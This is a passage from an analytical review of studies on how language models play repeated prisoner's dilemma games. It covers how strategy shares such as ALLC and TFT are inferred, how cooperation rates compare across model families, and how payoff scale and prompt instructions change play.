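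Pal and colleagues had also asked each model, 50 times per situation, what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. When told that they had cooperated and their partner had defected, four of the five models chose to defect every time, and Llama chose to cooperate in 13 of 50 trials. So none of the five answered as an ALLC player would. GPT-4o answered like a memory-one GRIM player, cooperating only after mutual cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

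These answers come from single questions about an invented previous round, whereas the models saw the full history in the ten-round games. They might have been more forgiving in a real game after nine rounds of cooperation. Still, the answers show that models that would retaliate against a defection can cooperate in every round.

Conditional players can also cooperate in every round of some games and defect in every round of others. If two copies of a model each toss a coin for the opening move and then play TFT, both cooperate throughout in a quarter of games and both defect throughout in another quarter. In the rest they take turns cooperating, so each cooperates in half the rounds. The result is *a* = 0.25, *d* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.5, although both players respond to their partner in every round after the first.

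The supplement by Han and colleagues calls play at the extremes "unconditional" and describes Qwen as switching between two pure strategies. The counts alone don't support that description, because they show only that a player's moves stayed constant.

### Defection because the end is near

An announced last round can change *a* far more than the mean. When Pal and colleagues told the same models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 still cooperated in the first nine rounds of every game but defected in the last. The other models still cooperated throughout. If each pairing counts as one game, there are 30 records, six of them from GPT-5. The mean falls only from 1 to 0.98, but *a* falls from 100 to 80 percent.

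*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives cooperation rates for each round of ten-round games with a known end, averaged over several cooperation games that include the prisoner's dilemma. These rates limit the two shares. A player who always cooperates counts toward the rate in every round, so *a* can't exceed the lowest of the ten rates. The fraction of records with any cooperation can't exceed their sum.

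| Model | Cooperation by round | What follows for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% in round 1, above 54% through round 9, 0% in round 10 | *a* is 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.9% in round 10 | *a* is at most 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% in every round | *d* is at least 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds before the last one, when its partner could no longer respond. Its *a* is still zero, which makes it look as if it never commits to cooperation. Counting the same shares over the first nine rounds as well would distinguish a model like this from one that mixes its moves throughout.

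Dropping the last round wouldn't show whether GPT-5 Nano was following ALLD or backward induction, because both predict defection in every round. A game with a random ending would be a better test. A model that defected only because it knew when the game would end should cooperate more if the ending were random, at least with a partner that rewards cooperation. The other models show little sign of full backward induction, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating only at the very end.

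### Two instructions in one pool

A dataset can also contain extremes because it pools games played under opposite instructions. Qwen's overall mean cooperation rate of 0.435 combines copies that cooperated in about 7 percent of rounds with copies that cooperated in about 80 percent, so few games may have a rate close to that average.

If every copy had cooperated at random at the overall rate of 0.435, about 0.4 percent of records would have shown all cooperation or all defection. If each had instead cooperated at random at the rate for its own instruction, about 29 percent would have, because a player that cooperates only 7 percent of the time will often go ten rounds without cooperating. The persona instructions could therefore account for nearly half of the 60.4 percent of records at these extremes, even without any consistency from round to round. The rest may reflect such consistency,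 or differences between languages and payoff scales.

Separate shares for each persona still wouldn't show how the model plays by default, because every copy in the corpus received one of the two personas. The overall shares describe a population that the researchers designed to have equal numbers of each.

### Reporting a share as a range

Most of these problems require a better experiment, but a researcher can at least report the range of ALLC shares that the moves support. The lower end is the fraction of all records that fit ALLC and no other candidate strategy, and the upper end is the fraction that fit ALLC, whether or not they also fit another candidate.

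Han and colleagues' corpus contains about 6,840 records of complete cooperation. In about 2,670 of them, the other player defected early enough that TFT and WSLS would have defected in response, so only ALLC fits. In the other 4,170 or so, ALLC, TFT and WSLS all fit. The ALLC share is therefore between 11.1 and 28.5 percent. The next table uses the published counts to give this range for each of the four rules, along with the share of labels that Han and colleagues' combined method assigned to each.

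| | Only this rule fits | This rule fits | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 11.1% | 28.5% | 47.1% |
| **ALLD** | 11.1% | 11.1% | 31.0% |
| **TFT** | 0.5% | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| **WSLS** | 0.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |

The figures in the middle column overlap because one record can fit several rules. The ALLD range is a single value because the other three rules all open with cooperation, though adding suspicious TFT to the list would widen it.

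The shares of players labeled with each unconditional strategy are well above their ranges. The labels include records that only resemble a rule, such as nine cooperative moves and one defection. A player following ALLC might produce such a record through an execution error, so the upper end of the ALLC range limits only the share of players whose moves match ALLC exactly, not the share who intend to cooperate unconditionally.

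The width of the range depends on how well the test provoked the players. For ALLC it is 17.4 percentage points, which is the share of records in which a player always cooperated and the partner gave it no reason to stop. In Pal and colleagues' open-ended games, ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS all fit every record, so the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. More games of the same kind would not narrow it, but an opponent that defects in round 1 would reduce it to zero for these four strategies.

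### What to publish with the shares

A reader who wants to interpret or recalculate the range also needs:

- the opponents, the instructions each player received and what the players knew about the ending, along with how often an opponent defected early enough for a response;
- every candidate rule, including its opening move;
- the fraction of records that fit no candidate, with their average cooperation rate;
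- the uncertainty of both ends of the range, calculated over whole games.

Anwar and Georgalos show why the opponents' actual moves matter. Among people playing GPT-5.2, they estimate that the share of GRIM was 43 percentage points lower with chat before every round than with chat before each game. The estimated share of ALLC with chat before every round was 40 percent. They conclude that repeated communication made people cooperate unconditionally with the AI. That may be right, but it also made defections rarer, which left less evidence to tell ALLC from GRIM. Publishing the number of provocations for each version would help readers judge how much of the shift reflects a change in strategy.

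Adding strategies to the candidate list can reduce the lower end of the range even if the records stay the same. A strategy that is slower to retaliate than TFT would also fit some of the 2,670 records that now count as ALLC alone. Adding GRIM would not change the range, because when a player always cooperates, any defection by the opponent that rules out TFT also rules out GRIM.

Unmatched records need their own category because they make up about 60 percent of this corpus. Leaving them out of the total would raise the ALLC share from 28.5 percent to about 70 percent.

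Whole games are the right unit for estimating uncertainty because the two players in a game influence each other. If one copy cooperates throughout, the other is more likely to do so too, so the second record adds less information than a record from a new game would. Han and colleagues therefore draw whole games at random, with replacement, to build a sample as large as the original. They repeat this 1,500 times for their main results and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the estimates.

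The correction is small for the full corpus but large for parts of it. If the two records in each game always matched, the margin of error on the 28.5 percent would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all the records were independent. One model in one language at one payoff scale has only 40 games, so the margin on a share of the same size would be about 14 points instead of 10.

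Resampling also fails when a share is zero. If none of the 40 games contains an all-cooperative record, no sample drawn from them can contain one, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For 40 independent games, the exact 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true share is about 7 percent.

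## How the shares differ between model families

Researchers who compare model families sometimes estimate how often each model follows ALLC, ALLD or another strategy, but more often they measure only its cooperation rate. That rate can narrow the range of possible strategy shares but isn't enough to determine them.

### Shares for four older models

Huynh and colleagues published strategy shares for four models that are now old. ALLC made up 31.7 percent of the labels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26.4 percent for GPT-4o and 26.1 percent for Mistral Large. ALLD made up 19.7 percent for Mistral Large and 10.2 percent for GPT-4o, the lowest ALLD share of the four. WSLS was the most common label for GPT-4o, at 34.1 percent, and for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5 percent.

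These are shares of labels rather than players, because one player can receive several labels. Huynh and colleagues kept only the games in which their classifier gave one strategy a probability above 90 percent for each player, and they counted only the first player. If that player's record also fitted other strategies, they added those labels too. A player who cooperates for ten rounds with a steady cooperator adds one label each to ALLC, TFT and WSLS, while a player who always defects adds a single label to ALLD.

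This makes constant defectors look rarer than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 players always cooperate, with partners who never defect, and the other 40 always defect. Of their 220 labels, 27 percent are ALLC, 27 percent TFT, 27 percent WSLS and 18 percent ALLD. Mistral Large's labels are distributed almost this way, with 29.9 percent for TFT and 24.3 percent for WSLS. A mixture of constant cooperators and constant defectors could produce much the same figures, though Huynh and colleagues take the even spread to mean that the model has no dominant tendency.

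The uncertainty is just as large for GPT-4o. The share of its players that fit ALLD could be anywhere from 10 to 23 percent, and the share that fit ALLC from 26 to 60 percent, depending on how many of its records received several labels. The confidence filter may also discard more games for one model than for another.

Other parts of the article don't fit these shares well. The games it describes in detail used Claude 3.5 Haiku, not Sonnet, with prompts in English and Vietnamese. The shares cover five languages and evidently come from other games. The article's conclusion describes Llama as often defecting throughout, although nearly half of Llama's labels are WSLS. An appendix describes first players as mostly ALLD, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Differences of a few points between these families therefore mean very little.

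### Five models, one situation at a time

Pal and colleagues asked five models what they would do in each situation, rather than labelling whole games. Their prompt described an interaction with "another agent" and never mentioned a game, cooperation or defection. They called the moves L and R, gave the usual payoffs in words and asked for a single letter without an explanation. They chose settings that make the models' answers fairly predictable. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials, with the model's own last move listed first.

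| Model | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 |

After mutual defection, Claude always cooperated, GPT-4o never did, Gemini did in 21 trials, and Llama did in 28. None of the five rows matches ALLC or ALLD. Claude comes closest to ALLC because it defects in only one of the five situations. Theorists call this strategy Forgiver. Pal and colleagues place GPT-5 between Forgiver and WSLS, which differ only in what a player does after exploiting its partner.

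A single defection makes Forgiver behave very differently from ALLC. Against an ALLD player, it cooperates every other round, as WSLS does. In a game with a continuation probability of 0.9, it earns about 4.7 points against ALLD, while ALLC earns nothing. Unlike WSLS, it never takes advantage of an ALLC player, because it returns to cooperation after an accidental defection.

In an endless game, all five strategies are Nash equilibria that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves. In a game that lasts 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are still equilibria. Claude's narrowly fails because an ALLD player alternately earns 5 and 1 against it. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the ALLD player comes out slightly ahead because the 5 comes first.

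#### Changing the game or adding a sentence

Pal and colleagues then varied x, the number of points a player lost by cooperating, from 0 to 10, while the partner always gained 10. Llama played ALLC when x was 0, but there is no dilemma at that value. GPT-5 approached ALLD when x was close to 10. Gemini and GPT-4o moved from WSLS towards GRIM as x rose. Gemini's version of GRIM opened with a defection. Claude kept to Forgiver at every value of x below 10.

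Claude's strategy also did not change with the expected length of the game. It played Forgiver whether the game had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending after each round, although at 50 percent a game lasts only two rounds on average. Llama switched to GRIM when the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending, a detail that many experiments include by default.

Adding one sentence about the player's aims could push the models all the way to either unconditional strategy.

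| Added sentence | Strategy |
|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | ALLD in all five, with some hesitation in the first round from GPT-5 and Llama |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | ALLD in four, GRIM in Llama |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | ALLD or nearly so in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, GRIM in Llama, a variant of WSLS in GPT-5 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | ALLC in Claude and GPT-4o, Forgiver in the others |
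| "Be a saint." | ALLC in four, Forgiver in Llama |

The instruction to maximise points matters most when comparing studies, because many researchers include something like it in their prompts. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o would look like conditional cooperators in a study without the instruction and like ALLD players in a study with it.

Claude's strategy also changed when Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds instead of one. It now defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, so it was no longer playing Forgiver. The other four models still always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

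#### A tournament of the inferred strategies

Pal and colleagues calculated how the five would do in tournaments against each other, using their strategies from 15 experiments: the original, one with the added sentence "Play like a pro", four with different chances of ending and nine with different costs. They scored each tournament with and without matches between a strategy and its copy. Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments with these matches and 11 of the 15 without them, while GPT-4o won none.

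Recovery from defection probably explains part of this. In the original experiment, Gemini opened with a defection in 18 percent of trials. GPT-4o would then defect for the rest of the game, while Claude would offer cooperation again after each round of mutual defection, and Gemini would accept about 42 percent of the time. The result also depends on which strategies enter, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. Nearly all the strategies cooperate with a cooperator, but against a steady defector, GPT-4o's GRIM would earn 9 points per game and Claude's Forgiver 4.7.

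### Cooperation rates for 25 models

The widest comparison reports cooperation rates, not strategy shares. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso labels these figures prisoner's dilemma rates in the main illustration, but they are averages over ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The others include three games about contributing to a common fund and one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff is 7, which is high enough that some of the recorded defections could be part of a friendly arrangement to take turns defecting.

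The supplement also gives each model's cooperation rate after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. These two rates come closer to showing the model's strategy.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
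| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

An ALLC player cooperates after every defection, so at most 4.5 percent of Opus 4.6's rounds after a defection can have come from games in which it played ALLC. Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in the comparison, but it almost never played ALLC, and its responses are close to TFT. Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral, cooperated about half as often overall, but the same upper limit for it is 24.1 percent. A ranking by cooperation rate can therefore differ from a ranking by ALLC share.

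Because ALLD never cooperates after cooperation, the same reasoning limits its share of the rounds after a cooperative move to the fraction in which the model defected. That limit is 7.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 97.9 percent for GPT-5 Nano, whose play was therefore close to ALLD. Affonso also calls GPT-5 Mini an unconditional defector, but it did respond to its opponents, though weakly, cooperating nearly four times as often after cooperation as after defection.

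Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges like GRIM, because they hardly ever cooperated after a defection. That doesn't distinguish GRIM from TFT, which also defects after a defection. The two strategies differ only once the opponent has returned to cooperation, and a rate that pools all rounds after cooperation mixes those rounds with rounds from games in which nobody had defected.

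### Developers, opponents and generations

The published rates only weakly support Affonso's conclusion that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between them, but a random division into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so knowing the developer often does little to predict a particular model's rate.

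The models also faced different opponents. Nine flagship models played only against scripts, once in each pairing. The other 16, mostly cheaper ones, played against scripts, copies of themselves and one another, five times in each pairing. Splitting the models into these two groups accounts for 36 percent of the variation, almost as much as splitting them by their seven developers.

Anthropic's four flagship models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, and its two cheaper Haiku models about 40 percent. Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with capacity. But opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the moves that Opus 4.6 could respond to, compared with only 50 percent for Haiku 4.5. If both models had responded to the same mixture of moves at the rates in the table, the gap between them would have been 12 to 17 percentage points instead of 32. The models may have caused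 some of the difference in their opponents' moves, since a TFT script keeps cooperating with a player who cooperates. The comparison can't separate this effect from the choice of opponents.

#### Comparing like with like

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across generations of Google models. The OpenAI rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. The next table separates the size classes, and the models in each row played under the same design.

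| Size class | Cooperation rates, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Cooperation fell eightfold among OpenAI's Mini models and tenfold among its Nano models. Its full-size models show no steady decline. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference, and the margins of error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap. Cooperation rose almost sevenfold among Google's Flash models but fell by about 20 points from one version of its Pro models to the next. The decline at OpenAI and the rise at Google are therefore limited to particular product lines.

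Affonso's practical warning about replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini is also overstated. On the published rates, the switch would raise defection from 49.7 to 93.7 percent of moves, which is slightly less than double. Affonso warns an organisation making the switch that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

The full-size GPT-5 was not among the 25 models. It played in the ten-round games run by Pal and colleagues and cooperated in at least the first nine rounds of every one. GPT-5 Nano's results therefore can't represent its whole generation.

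### The last round

In the last round of Affonso's ten-round games, which the players knew was the last, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56 to 59 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time at that point, according to earlier experiments that Affonso cites.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, partly because their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. But a tit-for-tat (TFT) player would also cooperate in the last round if its opponent had cooperated in the one before. The models' cooperation rates after an opponent's cooperation and defection fit TFT and rule out unconditional cooperation. Affonso also allows that the models may not have applied backward induction.

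The difference depends only partly on which company made the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 percent in round nine to 32.2 percent in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, almost exactly as the Gemini models did.

Together with the games of Pal and colleagues, these results suggest that newer OpenAI and Google models defect more often in a round they know is the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated in that round, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 Pro models almost always or always defected. The two sets of prompts differ, so this is a reasonable conjecture and not a measured trend. Claude Sonnet 4 also cooperated to the end, as later Claude models often did.

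### Does reasoning make models defect?

Some earlier work found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models always defected in social dilemmas with a single round. This group included large and small models, with and without reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the defection.

Affonso's data lead to a similar conclusion for repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 and 26.5 percent. DeepSeek R1, which reasons, cooperated 36.6 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V3, which doesn't, 31.0 percent. R1 and V3 also differ in their training, so the Haiku and Flash comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better, and in both the effect is tiny.

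The single-round results of Tewolde and colleagues also show that none of the six models followed ALLC under those instructions, since an ALLC player would cooperate in a single round too. Repeating the game made cooperation possible, though an ALLD player would still have defected. This cooperation fell sharply when the partners varied. It held up better when players could sign contracts that attached payments to their moves, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew.

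These six models were told to pursue their own payoff and mostly gave self-interested reasons for their moves. Their defection in single rounds therefore resembles what three of Pal and colleagues' models did when told to maximise their points. It doesn't show what the six would do without such a goal.

### Small open models beside people

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The models chose between blue and yellow in each of 100 rounds. Gao and Raffo prompted them to maximise their total points but also told them that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to calculate.

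People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. The models didn't reproduce this drop.

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemma 7B** | 93% | 88% |
| **Phi Mini MoE** | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87 percent in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. The conditions differed slightly for people and models. When partners changed, the model that Gao and Raffo measured played against a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier rounds.

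Qwen cooperated in every round, as ALLC would, but its score shows that its partner never defected. It earned 300 points in 100 rounds in both conditions, and mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round while cooperating with a defector earns none. TFT, GRIM and WSLS would therefore have produced the same record. So would always choosing the first option listed, since the prompt lists blue, the cooperative choice, before yellow, and Gao and Raffo describe no trial with the colours swapped.

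The study leaves repeated runs of each condition to future work, so the differences between these models could partly be chance. Phi's change from 28 to 50 percent is particularly uncertain because its rate also varied considerably within each game. The high rates of Qwen, Gemma and Falcon still show that an instruction to maximise points doesn't push every model towards ALLD.

### Strategy shares among people

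Cooperation rates for people are easy to find, but they don't identify the strategies people used. Anwar and Georgalos used SFEM to estimate those strategies for people playing GPT-5.2 or another person, which gives a human reference for ALLC and ALLD. The continuation probability in their games was 0.8. Each player received 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 37 and the cooperator 0.

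Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds and mainly played ALLD and GRIM. A single exchange of messages before each game raised cooperation to 84 percent and reduced the estimated share of ALLD to zero, so the human share of ALLD isn't a fixed reference point either.

The partner mattered as well. With chat before every round, the estimated shares were as follows.

| | ALLC | TFT |
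|---|---|---|
| **People playing GPT-5.2** | 40% | 0% |
| **People playing another person** | 15% | 40% |

People also cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with GPT-5.2 than with one another, so there were fewer defections that could be used to distinguish ALLC from TFT. Anwar and Georgalos therefore describe the estimates as play consistent with a strategy. They write that earlier experiments between people mainly found conditional cooperation, especially GRIM and TFT, which also suggests that 40 percent is unusually high for ALLC.

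The 15 percent for people and the 31.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not directly comparable, because the two methods count players differently. SFEM divides all the players between the strategies on its list, so a record that fits both ALLC and TFT counts once in total, whereas Huynh and colleagues count it once for each strategy. The payoffs, the length of the game and the chance to chat also differ.

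GPT-5.2 allows a closer comparison, because Anwar and Georgalos applied the same method to both the model and the human side of the game. TFT described the model best in all three conditions. The model rarely defected first, and after a defection it punished for longer than people did. If either side cooperated unconditionally, it was the human side. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two copies of GPT-3.5 mostly played cooperative strategies such as ALLC and TFT. The copies hardly responded to changes in the payoff for cooperation or in the chance of another round.

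### What holds across the studies

The most consistent finding is that recent large models usually cooperate with a cooperator and stop after a defection. This is true of four of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned, of GPT-5.2 and of the Claude flagships that Affonso tested. Fontana and colleagues had already tested three older models against random opponents and found that none played unconditionally. High cooperation in these families is therefore poor evidence that they play ALLC. There is better evidence that GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, but only in games with a known end, where backward induction also leads to defection.

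Rankings of model families are much less consistent between studies, as Llama 3.3 70B shows. Pal and colleagues found that it always opened with cooperation and always cooperated after mutual cooperation, which would place it among the most cooperative models. Affonso found that it cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time, which would place it near the bottom, and that it cooperated less often after cooperation than after defection.

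Knowing when the game would end can't explain this, because it made no difference to Llama in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Affonso used a wider set of games and opponents, and a setting that makes answers more variable. The labels may also have confused the model, because the letter for cooperation could be J in one round and F in the next, according to the supplement. If the history kept the old letters, a model that copied its partner's last letter would sometimes have made the opposite move. Running both prompts against the same opponents would show which difference matters.

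The newest flagship models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published evidence for all three consists of cooperation rates from single games against scripted opponents. These rates don't support a forecast for the models' successors, since the rate doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and fell by more than a third from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

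## Checking whether the shares are stable

Llama 3.3 70B looked highly cooperative in one study and mostly uncooperative in another, but the two tests differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. A stability check changes one feature of a test and keeps the rest the same. The result is hard to judge if the change could give a player a good reason to act differently, so the clearest check changes something that shouldn't affect the player's choices.

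### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number leaves a prisoner's dilemma unchanged. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is still the better move in a single round. The lowest continuation probability at which GRIM can sustain cooperation is still (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), or 0.5. If TFT earned more than ALLD against some opponent before, it still does. Theory therefore predicts no change in the cooperation rate or in any strategy's share.

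This prediction assumes that the player cares only about the printed payoffs and doesn't react to how the numbers look. Han and colleagues state both assumptions and point out that their prompts contain other things a player might respond to. These include the police story and the instruction to be cooperative or selfish, which stay the same while the numbers grow or shrink.

Suppose a player dislikes betraying a partner as much as it dislikes an extra penalty of 5. With Han and colleagues' baseline penalties, defecting in a single round saves 2 if the other player cooperates and 4 if the other player defects, so this player cooperates. If every penalty is ten times as large, defecting saves 20 or 40, and the player defects. A player with a fixed liking for cooperation should therefore cooperate less often as the payoffs grow. This behavior is rational, but it means the cooperation rate depends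 on the payoffs as much as on the player's preferences.

The scale of the payoffs does matter in some evolutionary models. In the replicator equation, larger payoffs only make the population change faster. In a finite population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more, larger payoff differences also make the copying more reliable. Han and colleagues calculated the long-run shares of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS among 100 players who err in 5 percent of moves. ALLD's share rises from 27 percent at the smallest payoff scale to almost 100 percent at the largest. But this effect comes from competition between players, so it gives a single language model no reason to change its moves.

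### What happened when the payoffs changed

The next table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates for each of Han and colleagues' five main models across the ten payoff scales. Each scale is a multiple of the baseline penalties.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 (scale 0.25) | 0.452 (scale 1) | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.399 (scale 100) | 0.494 (scale 0.1) | 0.095 |
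| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 (scale 1,000) | 0.872 (scale 0.25) | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 (scale 0.01) | 0.680 (scale 5) | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 (scale 0.01) | 0.910 (scale 2) | 0.636 |

The highest of ten rates will always exceed the lowest, even if scale has no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one. For Claude, about four of the 2,000 shuffles did. All five models therefore fail the check, although Claude's range is small enough to make little difference to most conclusions.

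Grok's failure is large enough to reverse how a researcher would describe the model. At the smallest scale it defected in nearly three quarters of its moves, and at twice the baseline it cooperated in nine out of ten. Its cooperation rate was 0.877 at ten times the baseline, then fell to 0.654 at a hundred times and rose to 0.865 at a thousand times. A researcher who had tested only two or three scales could have reported a rise, a fall or no change.

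A fixed preference for cooperation can't explain the results for Grok or GPT-5.4 Nano, because both cooperated far less at the smallest scale than at the largest. Gemini and Qwen did move in the direction this explanation predicts. Other explanations that Han and colleagues consider are how models process small decimals, differences in training between companies, and a distorted version, learned from text, of how people respond to stakes. In experiments with people, larger stakes usually have modest effects, which appear when the sums are large compared with the players' income. The models' behavior changed most at or below the baseline, where the stakes would seem small to anyone.

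In a small extra test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, printing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 0.01. Changing the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places in both cases, changed it by 0.096. The number of decimal places therefore probably isn't enough to explain the effect of scale in this model, though writing the numbers as words might still matter.

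The effect doesn't depend on how a game develops, because it appears in the first round, when a player has only the prompt to go on. Grok's rate of opening with cooperation varied by 0.762 across the scales. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's varied by 0.367, almost twice as much as its cooperation rate in later rounds did. Opening rates are based on fewer moves, so they vary more by chance, but chance can't account for a range as large as Grok's.

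### What happened to the shares

Across all six models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of records with no cooperation fell from 21.3 percent at the smallest scale to 8.9 percent at the largest, and the share with cooperation in every round rose from 24.2 to 29.0 percent. The average cooperation rate rose from about 0.50 to 0.60, while the average within the mixed records stayed close to 0.5. So nearly all the extra cooperation came from changes in the shares of records at the two extremes.

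The 12.4-point fall in constant defection is a stronger result than the 4.8-point rise in constant cooperation. With 1,200 games at each scale, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.5 percentage points between two scales if the two records in a game always matched. The fall is well beyond that, but the rise is not much larger. Constant cooperation also showed no steady trend over the ten scales, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 between its share and the scale.

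The shares can change even when the cooperation rate is stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate at the smallest scale (0.407) and the largest (0.401). But the fraction of its records that fit exactly one of the four rules fell from 20.0 to 3.5 percent, and the fraction labelled ALLC fell from 27.0 to 14.0 percent.

The effects of the instructions also reversed. At the smallest scale, Claude's "cooperative" copies cooperated in about 30 percent of moves and its "selfish" copies in about 51 percent. At the largest scale, the cooperative copies cooperated in 51 percent of moves and the selfish ones in 30 percent. There were equal numbers of each, so the overall rate hardly changed.

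### Why an average can look stable

Averaging several models hides opposite changes in the same way. Between the smallest and largest scales, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate rose by about 0.22 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell by 0.11, but their average rose by only about 0.05.

The next table shows the same thing for the strategy labels, which record the rule that each record most resembles.

| Model | ALLC, scale 0.01 | ALLC, scale 1,000 | ALLD, scale 0.01 | ALLD, scale 1,000 |
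|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 18.0% | 79.0% | 66.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 29.8% | 50.7% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.0% | 14.0% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 42.0% | 33.8% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.8% | 51.5% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| **Average** | 38.1% | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.3% |

Averaged across the five models, ALLC was somewhat more common and ALLD less common with larger payoffs, but only Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano followed this pattern. In the other three models, ALLC became less common and ALLD slightly more common.

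The cooperation rate averaged over the five models had a range of 0.154 across the ten scales, while the individual models' ranges averaged 0.249. Collecting more games would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't resemble any of the models. Han and colleagues found that scale alone accounted for 5.8 percent of the variation in cooperation, while differences in how models responded to scale accounted for 17.9 percent. Without Grok, the effect common to the remaining models was no longer distinguishable from chance, even though each of them still responded to scale.

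### Told to be cooperative, told to be selfish

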